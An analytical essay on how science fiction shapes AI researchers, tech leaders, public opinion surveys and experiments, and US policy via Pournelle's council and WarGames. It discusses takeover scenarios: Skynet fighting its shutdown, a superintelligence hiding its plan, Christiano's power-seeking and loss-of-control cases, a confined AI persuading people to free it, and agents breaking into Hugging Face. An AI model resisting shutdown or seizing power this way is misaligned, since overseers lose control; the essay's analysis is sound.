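Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard studied such influences more systematically. In twenty interviews for *What AI researchers read*, they asked UK researchers about their leisure reading, and they combined the answers with evidence others had published. They found that literature plays a part in research focus, career choice, the formation of a community, communication with the public, ethical thinking and the modelling of possible futures.

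The individual answers are more modest than the list. A researcher in network technology said *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface but hadn't given them their ideas. A researcher who studies computing and emotion said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour. One interviewee said Asimov's robot stories were a key influence on their wanting to work in cognitive robotics, like Asimov's robot psychologist Susan Calvin. On ethical questions, one mentioned Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* and another mentioned Andrei Tarkovsky's films. When the interviewees talked about the future, they mostly cited science fiction, including Banks's Culture novels.

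Dillon thinks the stories that circulate among AI researchers may attract some newcomers to the field and put off others. The interviews suggested that white British and American men wrote most of these stories. According to Dillon, a major British AI centre had named two communal areas after Asimov and Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them.

Even if Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard had picked the twenty researchers at random, an answer given by one of them could plausibly be shared by anywhere from about 0.1% to 25% of all researchers. A larger sample also wouldn't remove the bias of the method, because people who spend an interview discussing books will look for ways the books mattered, and they can't easily say what they would have worked on without them. And a novel may help someone think about ethics without changing their views on AI risk.

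Dillon calls the study a start and has asked for larger ones that compare media and scientific fields. Newer research has mostly looked at the general public. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction* (2026), a Hungarian review of English-language work published up to 2025, concludes that the effects of such stories are complex and depend heavily on context.

### The Culture and *Her* as goals

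Several people who run or fund technology companies have named novels that inspired them. According to Big Think, Sergey Brin of Google picked Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon picked Iain M. Banks's Culture series. The Culture is a rich interstellar society of humanoids and machines. Vastly intelligent AIs called Minds run most things there and treat people kindly. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, named three of SpaceX's landing drones after Banks's starships. In 2018 he wrote on Twitter that he was a "utopian anarchist" of the kind best described by Banks.

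Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also drew on Banks's novel *The Player of Games* in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". In the novel, a visitor from the Culture beats a brutal emperor at the game that decides who rules the empire. Amodei used the story to suggest that fairness and cooperation can win even in a contest designed to reward ruthlessness. He also warned in the essay against describing the future of AI in too "sci-fi" a tone, because people would take it less seriously.

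Banks wrote about a society whose Minds already cared about people, and he didn't explain how anyone could make sure of that. A company that takes the Culture as a goal and wants to build something like a Mind has to solve that problem. Because the Culture has no money, and therefore no billionaires, the company may not want to copy all of it.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made his best-known reference to fiction in May 2024, when he posted the word "her" on the day OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT. In the film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with an AI assistant voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Johansson said that Altman had earlier asked her to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. OpenAI denied imitating her and said it had hired another actress, but it withdrew the voice that people found similar. The invitation is better evidence of the film's influence than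 the post, because it suggests that Altman wanted a particular feature of the film, the assistant's voice. The film is an odd model for a product, since the assistant turns out to be in love with hundreds of other users and finally leaves them all.

Campaigners have also tried to give the industry better goals. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI and other technologies, recalls that every early article about the institute's AI work "had a Terminator in it". The institute has since run a competition for teams to imagine worlds with friendly AI and supported a contest for hopeful television scripts. It also plans to give artists maps of how AI might develop, and hopes the resulting stories will give developers ideas.

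### The critics' case

Charles Stross writes science fiction about superhuman AI and sharply criticizes people who want to build it. He told Nautilus that very little science fiction can serve as a plan once you remove everything that breaks the laws of physics, and that authors more often mean what remains as a "horrible cautionary warning". He thinks people could build the world of *Snow Crash* but absolutely shouldn't. In the same discussion, the novelist Lois McMaster Bujold said that fiction rewards drama, whereas designing a product takes prudence and the involvement of lawyers, researchers and the public. A story in which everyone took sensible precautions might never be published, so novels show an unrepresentative selection of possible futures.

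Stross also thinks the singularity has become a "secular religion" for some people, in which AI arrives, turns us into AIs and takes us to heaven. In a talk described in The Space Review's *The rapture of the wonks*, he credited the idea of the singularity to Vinge but said that later writers had "contaminated" it. Yudkowsky's message of September 1998 fits Stross's description well. It ends with a vision of the "Final Dawn", and Yudkowsky was ready to accept a painful death as his only reward, though he thought that people might instead survive and be upgraded. His commitment hardly depended on the odds, which makes it closer to faith than to planning, although he was 18 at the time and later abandoned much of what he had written.

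Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, made the criticism political in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. Musk had given the example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang answered that technology companies already behave like this when they pursue growth regardless of the harm to everyone else. He suggested that their founders imagine a superintelligence as ruthless because they are picturing their own kind of capitalism. Stross similarly said in his talk that corporations already act much as an AI might. He worried less about AI enslaving people than about some people using it to take away others' control over their own lives.

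The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in a 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the attempt to build artificial general intelligence inherits the eugenic ambition to create superior beings. They think this ambition draws money and attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. They also argue that nobody can properly test whether such a system is safe. A bridge or a drug is tested against a stated purpose, but nobody can define the proper use of a system that is supposed to do everything.

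These critics make a strong case that a small group of wealthy people read similar books when they were young and now have the means to act on them. They can keep the parts they like, such as the talking assistant, and drop the abolition of money. TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI* makes the same complaint, that too many builders chase the promise in these stories and ignore their warnings about inequality and power. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, says in the article that science fiction is "not to blame", because people have always both told stories and been shaped by them. That may excuse the novelists, but executives are still responsible for which lessons they chose to learn.

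### Whether the origin of an idea matters

The usual reply is that an idea can be true wherever it came from. Vinge's argument about the prisoner in the house may be wrong because extra speed helps less than he thought, or because the guards can check the advice before acting on it, but knowing that he also wrote novels doesn't help anyone decide. The history is mixed in any case, since Good proposed the intelligence explosion in a technical paper before Kubrick filmed HAL and long before Vinge wrote about the singularity.

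Even if Chiang is right that founders imagine AI in the image of their companies, the comparison gives people a reason to take misaligned AI seriously, as well as a reason to regulate companies, because some companies have harmed a great many people while pursuing profit without any particular malice.

The reply also preserves the best part of Gebru and Torres's paper, their point about testing. That point would hold even if they were wrong about eugenics, so to rebut it, defenders of the industry would have to show how to test a system with no fixed purpose.

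A belief's origin does matter when nothing else supports it. Someone who expects machines to revolt in 2029 only because a film character gave that date should drop the date once they realize this, though they would still have no evidence that machines are safe.

Fictional sources matter more for goals than for predictions. An experiment might show whether a confined system can persuade people to release it, but no experiment can show that people ought to want the Culture. People who wouldn't choose to live under the Minds, however kind, can fairly ask why a few of Banks's admirers should make that choice for everyone.

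## The Terminator and public opinion about AI

Far more people have heard of the Terminator than of Iain M. Banks's Minds, and commentators often blame it for the public's fear of AI. *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels are about Skynet, a computer system that tries to exterminate humanity. Characters in the first two films briefly explain why.

In the first film, a soldier from the future describes a new defence computer that people had connected to everything and trusted to run it all. It became intelligent, "saw all people as a threat", including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the computer, Skynet, goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence from human decision-makers. When it becomes self-aware on 29 August, its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet fights back by launching missiles at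 Russia, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in the United States.

Neither speech mentions hatred. Skynet fights because people are about to switch it off, and it attacks Russia only to survive, which is a fair illustration of an instrumental goal. But the speeches last a minute or two, and most of the remaining screen time shows armed androids chasing people.

### The argument over the comparison

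Many people who explain AI risk to the public wish nobody would mention the Terminator. In March 2021 Matt Yglesias, the host of the podcast *The Weeds*, played the journalist Kelsey Piper a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the threat was real. Piper answered that AI risk doesn't look much like *Terminator*. She thought such films had damaged work on the subject, because people who imagine robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" coming after them with guns will find the whole idea ridiculous. Yudkowsky had complained in a 2018 interview about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said nobody sensible on his side of the argument expects computers to develop a spontaneous wish to hurt people.

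Skluug, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that these critics had misremembered the film. The clip that Yglesias played is the speech that describes Skynet defending itself. The critics may have been thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine calls humanity a plague. According to skluug, the films and the real worry both assume that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. An expert who denies any likeness to the films and then describes machines wiping out humanity will leave listeners wondering what they have misunderstood.

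The dialogue supports skluug about Skynet's motive. It doesn't refute Piper, because she was talking about what people imagine when someone mentions the film, and many of them may remember the androids better than the speeches. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI risk to newcomers, says that popular culture sees Skynet as malicious rather than amoral, and that a real AI would be unlikely to use human-shaped killer robots. It also lists some points in the films' favour, including their picture of an arms race that makes Skynet hard to avoid.

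People who ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* are not asking about time travel, and they can easily ignore that part of the film once somebody tells them to.

The war is a more serious problem. In the films, human survivors fight the machines for years and have a chance of winning. A superintelligence would probably not start a war it could lose, and people might not notice its plan until it was too late to respond. Skluug accepts this and says that the real danger would then be "worse than Terminator". But the difference also affects what people should do. They could wait to see whether the machines turned hostile only if they could win the war. Otherwise, they would have to act before anyone built such a machine. The heroes of *Terminator 2* do try to prevent Skynet's creation, by blowing up a laboratory.

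The comparison also fits some kinds of AI catastrophe better than others. Dylan Matthews argued in Vox that an AI disaster would be creepier than *The Terminator*, drawing on two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AI systems seek influence because it helps with almost any goal. Matthews took this to mean influence over people's opinions. Christiano replied that he had meant power in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". In the other, people gradually lose control to systems that pursue measurable targets instead of what people really want. That scenario has no Skynet and no moment when the machines attack, so someone watching for a Terminator could miss it.

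Skluug suspects that most experts who deny that AI risk resembles *The Terminator* do so to protect their credibility. People think the film's plot is silly, and experts don't want AI risk to sound silly too. Skluug calls these denials fundamentally dishonest and also short-sighted. The plot sounds silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity, so anyone who thinks this could happen will sound strange whether or not they compare it to the film.

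The charge of dishonesty is too strong, as skluug later conceded, because two things can be alike in some ways and different in others, and a speaker has to choose what to emphasize. An official with five minutes to spare may also decide that a visitor who mentions *The Terminator* got the worry from the film. For the general public, though, a familiar film could make an abstract danger feel real. Skluug gives the example of asteroids, and the philosopher Toby Ord credits the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to win political support for work on asteroid impacts. But those films came out after astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter, so the public already knew that such collisions happen. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

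Both sides are guessing about how audiences react. A researcher could test this by giving people the same explanation of AI risk and changing only the opening line, which would say that the risk is like *The Terminator*, say that it isn't, or mention no film. The researcher could then ask how seriously people took the danger and why they thought a machine might attack. Studies of audiences have mostly addressed broader questions.

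### Cultivation theory

Much of this research draws on cultivation theory, the hypothesis that heavy exposure to recurring media portrayals shifts people's beliefs about the real world towards those portrayals. George Gerbner and his colleagues developed it in the 1970s to explain the effects of all the television a person watches over many years. Later researchers suggested that a particular genre might have a stronger effect than television as a whole.

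The theory seems to predict that people who watch a lot of science fiction will be more afraid of AI, but only if the portrayals they see are mostly frightening. Science fiction also has friendly robots, such as R2-D2, WALL-E and the android Data from *Star Trek*, and a heavy viewer who sees as many of these as hostile ones might end up with no particular fear.

The Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, have described how AI is portrayed to Western audiences. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive Terminator with Doraemon, the pudgy robot cat who befriends a boy in Japanese comics and cartoons. At one of the workshops behind this work, a speaker presented an analysis of subtitles from over 100,000 films, which showed that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring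 theme in films about AI. One reason so many fictional AIs look human, according to the Royal Society write-up, is that film and television need bodies on the screen, and the simplest way to include a machine in a human drama is to have an actor play it.

None of this shows what audiences believe. The contrast with Japan fits cultivation theory, since people in Japan are also more positive about having an AI as a friend. But Japanese writers could instead have invented friendly robots because their readers already liked the idea.

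### What surveys have found

For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 people who answered, 42% gave a plausible definition, such as computers that learn or make decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction. Six named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*.

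The researchers then presented eight short statements about what AI might do, including these four:

| What AI might do | Had heard this | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |

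The last statement, which Cave and colleagues call the "uprising" narrative, comes closest to Skynet. But it doesn't mention machines attacking anyone, so the 30% who thought it likely were not necessarily expecting a war. People were slightly more worried about becoming unnecessary than about machines becoming more powerful.

The survey doesn't show where people got these ideas, and the researchers recommend further work to find out. British tabloids often print pictures of the Terminator, even beside fairly harmless stories about AI, but one result doesn't fit easily with the theory that newspapers spread the fear this way. People in the lower social grades, who have less education and income on average, were less likely to have heard of the uprising narrative than people in the higher grades (39% against 47%), which surprised the researchers. Men were more likely to have heard of it than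 women (48% against 39%), perhaps because publishers and studios long aimed science fiction at boys.

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that asked Americans more directly about films, television and games. It covered 1,222 people in the spring of 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. When asked what AI can do, about half ticked "replace human jobs" and 19% ticked "take over the world". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover.

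The researchers did report that people who thought entertainment showed AI realistically were 1.3 times as likely to believe AI could take over the world. This figure is a ratio of odds. Of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic, 108 (24%) believed a takeover was possible, compared with 33 (19%) of the 175 who found them unrealistic. A five-point gap between groups of these sizes could easily be chance. The paper still reports a statistically significant relationship, perhaps because its test also included people who were undecided about realism.

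Among respondents with a clear view of the future of AI, 83% of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who found them unrealistic. People who found the portrayals realistic were also far more likely to think they could feel affection for an AI. Trusting the films therefore doesn't seem to have meant believing in Skynet. Only 35% of respondents found the AI in the *Terminator* films realistic, against 54% for *Her*, so some of those who trusted films may have been thinking of a friendlier AI. People could also have formed their views of AI first and then judged the films by them.

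Before the survey, the researchers held focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas and showed them clips from *Terminator 2*. Only one participant thought a catastrophe was realistic. That person described a machine that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another, and that might accidentally turn the world to ash while trying to optimize some product. They expected nothing like the films. Piper and Yudkowsky want people to worry about a similar kind of accident, and this participant thought of it even after watching a clip of Skynet.

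These two surveys questioned people only once. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and reached 1,205 of them again that autumn. This let them test whether people who watched more science fiction in March had changed their minds about AI by the autumn, after allowing for their earlier attitudes, age, education, politics and several other factors.

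The researchers found that watching science fiction had no overall effect on support for AI. They measured support on a scale from 0 to 4 and viewing at four levels, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Support changed by 0.02 points with each level of viewing, so the rarest and most frequent viewers differed by about 0.06 points. With the margin of error, that difference could be anything from a fall of roughly 0.1 to a rise of roughly 0.2. Watching more television of all kinds also made no detectable difference, so the results don't support the original form of cultivation theory.

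Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the researchers' model predicted support of 2.89 for regular viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among people who never followed such news, predicted support was almost the same for both groups. Regular viewers who often discussed technology had lower predicted support (1.77) than those who never did (2.65).

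Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was more often positive than negative about AI, helped viewers dismiss the frightening films. Conversations may have dwelt on the frightening films because they are more exciting to talk about. The researchers had predicted the result for news but not the one for conversation, and they could probably have explained the opposite result for conversation too. Adding these combinations, and one between news and conversation, to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 48.5% to 49.3%. They may be real, but they are small, and another survey would need to replicate them before anyone relied on them.

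The study is also limited as a test of cultivation theory in particular, because it measured change over about six months in adults who had been watching films for decades. Someone frightened by *The Terminator* in 1984 would have been frightened in both surveys and shown no change. In the first survey, heavy viewers were not significantly more or less supportive of AI, which partly addresses this problem. But that comparison can't separate the effect of the films from the effect of whatever leads people to watch them.

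### The Terminator as an image of the worst case

Brewer and colleagues also asked what first came to mind when people thought of AI. About 11% of the full sample mentioned science fiction. *The Terminator* or Skynet was the most common example, but only 35 of 1,936 people named either one. Mentioning a fictional AI was not significantly related to support for real AI.

The Budapest students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed mentioned the Terminator much more readily, probably because the interviewers asked them to imagine a very bad future, while the British and American surveys had asked about AI in general. The Terminator is one of the first things many people think of when they imagine AI going wrong, but they don't seem to think of it whenever they hear about AI.

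When Vicsek and Pinter asked the same students to imagine a very good future, their answers became short and vague, along the lines of better healthcare and education. The students could borrow a detailed disaster from a film, but they had few stories of success to draw on. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and worry that people who can't picture a good future with AI will find it harder to argue for one.

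Surveys of attitudes would miss this kind of influence, because a student could expect AI to do more good than harm and still be unable to describe the good in any detail. But the interviews don't show that films caused the gap. People may find disasters easier to describe on any subject. Researchers could check this by asking similar students about the best and worst futures for something that films rarely cover, such as pensions. If the good future were just as vague, science fiction would not be the cause.

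The students were also not typical of the public, since they were all aged 19 to 23. Researchers can reach more people by asking which stories they already know. A chapter in *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) measured familiarity with four narratives about weaponized AI from English-speaking countries. The narratives came from both fiction and nonfiction, so someone familiar with one might have met it in a film or in the news.

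### What experiments have found

The former soldier Paul Scharre, who wrote a book about autonomous weapons, has wondered how the debate about these weapons would differ if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. ICDS (2018), a defence think tank in Estonia, quotes the passage. Researchers can't test this directly because the films already exist. They can only vary smaller things, such as a word, a picture or what people watch in an evening.

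Young and Carpenter varied the use of the label "killer robots" to test what they call, on the site Good Authority, the "enabling effect" of science fiction on political argument. Neither the label nor a reminder of films had a significant effect overall. Carpenter similarly reports that people supported a ban on autonomous weapons just as much when the question mentioned the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" as when it used a neutral description. She concludes that the weapons themselves frighten people and that campaigners are drawing on an existing fear, though she thinks the phrase affects how the media cover the campaign.

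A sample of 1,000 can rule out a large effect but not a small one. The researchers asked half the sample about films before asking about weapons, so they were comparing two groups of about 500. If half of one group opposed the weapons, the experiment would have about a four in five chance of detecting a difference of nine percentage points between the groups, but it would miss a difference of three points more than four times out of five. The result shows that reminding people of films doesn't greatly change their opinions, but a small effect remains possible, and even three points could matter in a close vote.

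People in Carpenter's field have many chances to be nudged in this way. *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014) includes her photograph of science-fiction imagery at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Someone who attends these meetings for years will see far more of this imagery than someone answering a questionnaire.

Pictures may have more effect than words, at least when the accompanying text gives the same impression of AI. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bingaman and others that paired pictures with short descriptions of AI. Some people saw menacing machines such as Skynet and Ultron, the villain of a Marvel film, and others saw helpful robots. The description presented AI either as a source of progress or as something that might get out of control. Support for AI was highest among people who saw helpful robots with the hopeful description,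 and lowest among those who saw menacing machines with the alarming one.

Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to testing Yudkowsky's complaint about newspaper illustrations. It suggests that a picture of Skynet beside an alarming article may reinforce the article's message. Whether that is good depends on whether the article is right, and people can become less supportive of AI without understanding why it might be dangerous. The researchers measured reactions just after people had seen the material, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

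The psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a control film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding afterward of what humanoid robots are. People with a clearer understanding tended to associate such robots more closely with themselves. The researchers argue that science fiction can give meaning to technologies that would otherwise seem disconcerting.

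The researchers decided who saw which film, so they can attribute the clearer understanding to the film. The link between understanding robots and identifying with them is weaker evidence, because people differed in both for reasons the researchers didn't control. Still, the study is evidence that science fiction can do more than frighten people. But one film can't represent the genre, and a film in which a robot hunted the heroine might have had the opposite effect.

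### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the Terminator comparison often also worry that stories about the end of the world draw attention away from existing problems such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* raised this concern. One said that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but don't make it the greatest risk.

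Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the worry in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the UK. According to the University of Zurich's 2025 announcement of the results, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI.

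The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more afraid of a catastrophe, but no less concerned about present problems. Whichever headlines they had read, respondents worried more about present problems than about extinction. The announcement doesn't give the size of these effects, but the results contradict the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever they read about last.

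Hoes and Gilardi tested short, news-style messages, so their results may not apply to fiction. Unlike a headline, a film isn't presented as fact, but it lasts two hours rather than a few seconds and gives the audience characters to care about. Its effect could therefore be weaker than a headline's or much stronger.

Distraction could also happen without changing what any individual worries about, because newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings. If editors fill the front page with a red-eyed robot, they have less room for a story about an algorithm that wrongly refuses people benefits, even if their readers would have cared about both. Researchers would have to study editors and committees to test this, since a survey of readers would not detect it.

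### Films, novels and the age of the evidence

These studies suggest that films have given people a shared idea of AI going wrong, and that a menacing picture may lower support for AI when the accompanying text is also alarming. There's little sign that people who watch more science fiction are generally more hostile to AI. The main evidence to the contrary is Young and Carpenter's finding that heavy viewers of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But autonomous weapons are a much narrower subject than AI, and someone could reasonably fear them while welcoming a program that reads X-rays.

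The weak results may partly reflect what the researchers measured. Brewer and colleagues asked about support for developing, funding, and banning AI. Someone might support more research because they think AI is dangerous, and those questions could miss a fear that a question about extinction would have revealed. The studies also group all science fiction together. If *The Terminator* makes people more afraid and *WALL-E* makes them less afraid, the two effects could cancel out in the results. To find out, researchers would need to ask about particular films or, better, assign people to watch different ones.

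Much of the evidence also predates the widespread use of chatbots. The two large American surveys date from 2020, when a film could easily have been someone's most vivid experience of a machine that talks. Vicsek and Pinter did half their interviews in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, and they think using AI may be changing which examples people draw on. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may rely less on Skynet, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 may have made Skynet seem more plausible. The 2020 surveys can't show which effect is larger.

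None of these studies isolates the effect of novels. Brewer and colleagues asked about shows and films, and recommend that future surveys also ask about books. Nader and colleagues covered films, television and games. Young and Carpenter asked about films, and Appel's participants watched one. Every specific work that people named in the UK survey was a film or television series. These results therefore provide almost no evidence about *The Mote in God's Eye* or the Culture novels, which have smaller audiences and take many hours to read. A novel could affect its readers more deeply than a film without the effect showing up in a national survey, because so few respondents would have read it.

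## Science fiction in government: Pournelle's advisory council, WarGames and later cases

A film that hardly changes its audience's average opinion could still matter if the president sees it. Presidents have sometimes talked about films they watched, and science-fiction writers have sent advice to the White House.

### Pournelle's council

Seven years after imagining an empire arguing over how to treat the Moties, Jerry Pournelle and Larry Niven tried to influence a real government. After Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November 1980, leading members of the American Astronautical Society and the L-5 Society, which campaigned for settlements in space, wanted to shape his space policy. Michaud (1986), in *Organizing for Politics*, recounts that Pournelle invited a selected group to a workshop at Niven's house on 30 January 1981. Neither of the expected chairmen could come, so Pournelle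 chaired the meeting and remained chairman afterwards. The group named itself the Citizens Advisory Council on National Space Policy. Despite its official-sounding name, Pournelle chose the members, and the L-5 Society, a foundation and some of the members paid for the work.

According to *Space, The Crucial Frontier* (Gluckman, 1981), about thirty people met for three days. They included aerospace executives, the former astronaut Gerald Carr, the novelist Poul Anderson and John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". Michaud's longer list adds Robert Heinlein, the physicist Freeman Dyson, a former head of NASA and Marvin Minsky.

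Gluckman doesn't mention Minsky, but he named only some of those present. The Citizens Advisory Council on National Space Policy's *Crucial Frontier 1981* (1981) lists both McCarthy and Minsky as members in spring 1981, and the National Space Society's *NSS Pays Tribute to Late NSS Governor Dr. Marvin Minsky* confirms that Minsky took part in the council. He was therefore certainly a member, but the evidence that he attended the first meeting comes from a history published five years later.

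The council urged Reagan to announce a bold plan for space, with an industrial park in low Earth orbit partly working by autumn 1988, the technology to build large structures in higher orbits, and a base on the Moon before the end of the century. It also proposed a cheaper set of projects to keep these options open: early work on the orbital base, a probe to Halley's Comet, research on solar power stations in space, and a mission to an asteroid or the Moon. By Gluckman's figures, these would have cost $105 million in the 1982 budget, about a sixth of what Reagan was cutting from NASA. Finishing the projects would have cost far more, with $200 billion needed for solar power alone.

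The first report also covered defence, and suggested that beam weapons in space "may develop into reliable missile defenses". About two years later, in a speech on 23 March 1983, Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The speech led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme nicknamed "Star Wars".

### Did the council influence Star Wars?

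Pournelle believed that senior people in the White House had read the council's reports and acted on them. He said that someone had carried the first one to the office of William Clark, a close adviser to Reagan, "within hours". The L-5 Society claimed that Richard Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser, had read it and that a copy had reached the president's desk. Pournelle also had complimentary letters from Reagan and from the president's science adviser, George Keyworth. But Victor Reis, who handled space issues for Keyworth, believed that the reports never reached Reagan and had little effect on policy. The letters prove that the White House knew about the council, but they don't prove that it acted on the council's advice.

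Heinlein went further than Pournelle and claimed that the report had led directly to Reagan's 1983 speech. The Space Review's *Forces of darkness and light* discusses the work of the historian Peter Westwick, who found no evidence from the time that the council had a direct role in the policy. He attributes the programme mainly to advances in lasers, electronics and sensors, disputes over how to protect American missiles from attack, and moral and political opposition to the nuclear arms race.

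Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* describes how the case for missile defence reached Reagan through the government itself. Robert McFarlane, then Clark's deputy, won Clark over and found an ally in Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy. Watkins argued for missile defence on 11 February 1983, when he and the other Joint Chiefs of Staff had lunch with Reagan. Reagan gave his speech less than six weeks later.

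McFarlane may link the two accounts, because Pournelle had a letter from him acknowledging that he had received the council's work. Michaud doesn't date the letter, and McFarlane may have written it after the speech, since the council produced another report on missile defence in August 1983. Even an earlier letter would show only that he had received a report, and his military colleagues could have told him about the same technology.

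Some people have looked for the council's influence in Reagan's wording. Pournelle said that the January 1984 State of the Union address contained language from the council's report, and Michaud found some similarities. The Space Review points out that Peter Vajk, who attended the first meeting, had written in 1978 that lasers in space would make missiles "totally obsolete", and that Reagan used the word "obsolete" in 1983. But the novelist Gregory Benford had also used the word in a 1981 magazine article, so its appearance in Reagan's speech can't show which of them the speechwriter had read.

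Westwick does think that space enthusiasts helped build support for missile defence before the programme began by arguing for it in public. The L-5 Society's magazine had discussed lasers for this purpose as early as 1976. Lowell Wood, a weapons physicist who belonged to the society and attended the council's first meeting, became one of the programme's best-known advocates. This more modest claim seems right, but it is about a large movement in which Pournelle and Niven were only two members. Moreover, any influence they had came from reports and personal contacts, so it is weak evidence for the influence of novels.

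The council dealt with space and defence, and its recommendations did not cover AI. It is evidence that two science-fiction writers had access to powerful people and knew two founders of AI research, but not that they influenced AI policy. The American government then had no policy on AI risk.

### Reagan and WarGames

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager searching for new computer games dials into a military computer by mistake and nearly starts a nuclear war. One danger in the plot is that outsiders can break into military computers. Another is that officers have given a machine control of the missiles because they no longer trust people to fire them. The machine is a fairly good example of misalignment because it acts without malice and keeps trying to win the game the boy asked it to play.

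The Reagan Library's log of films Reagan watched as president lists *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The journalist Fred Kaplan gives the best-known account of what happened next in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016). In his account, Reagan is discussing nuclear arms talks with his advisers and 16 members of Congress the following Wednesday when he puts down his notes and describes the plot in detail. He asks General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey replies that the problem is "much worse than you think".

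Kaplan thinks Reagan was asking whether someone could break into the government's most sensitive computers, and Vessey answered that question. But the words Kaplan quotes could also refer to the other danger in the film, the machine that controlled the missiles. If Vessey had understood the question that way, he would have needed to consult different experts, and the meeting might now be part of the history of AI policy.

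Vessey could reply quickly because he asked Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications and that other countries could learn to do the same to the United States. He also knew Willis Ware, an engineer who had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network that its users could reach from unprotected places.

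Ware had also helped the film's screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes. Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory*, his history of cyber war, that they weren't sure a boy with a telephone could reach a military computer. Ware told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends sometimes left a connection open. His warning thus reached the president through the film, sixteen years after he first gave it.

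Reagan signed a directive on computer security on 17 September 1984, fifteen months after he saw *WarGames*. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), also known as NSDD-145, created a steering group of senior officials and put the director of the NSA in charge of protecting government systems. The director could examine these systems for weaknesses, but only after telling the department concerned. It also directed the government to encourage and advise private companies whose computers held information important to national security.

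Many people thought this gave too much power to an agency that was not supposed to spy on Americans. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, got a law passed that overrode the directive. Kaplan writes that the subject then disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years, and that officials in the Clinton administration were shocked when hackers brought it back to their attention.

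### What the documents confirm

Documents from the time confirm the beginning and end of this story, but the connection between them depends mostly on Kaplan.

| Step | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan watches *WarGames* | 4 June 1983 | Film log at the Reagan Library |
| He asks Vessey whether it could happen | 8 June 1983 | Later account by Kaplan |
| Vessey says the problem is worse | About a week later | Later account by Kaplan |
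| Officials meet to rewrite an older directive | 29 August 1983 | CIA note from September 1983 |
| Reagan signs the new directive | 17 September 1984 | Text of the directive |
| Reagan's question leads to the directive | June 1983 to September 1984 | Later account by Kaplan |

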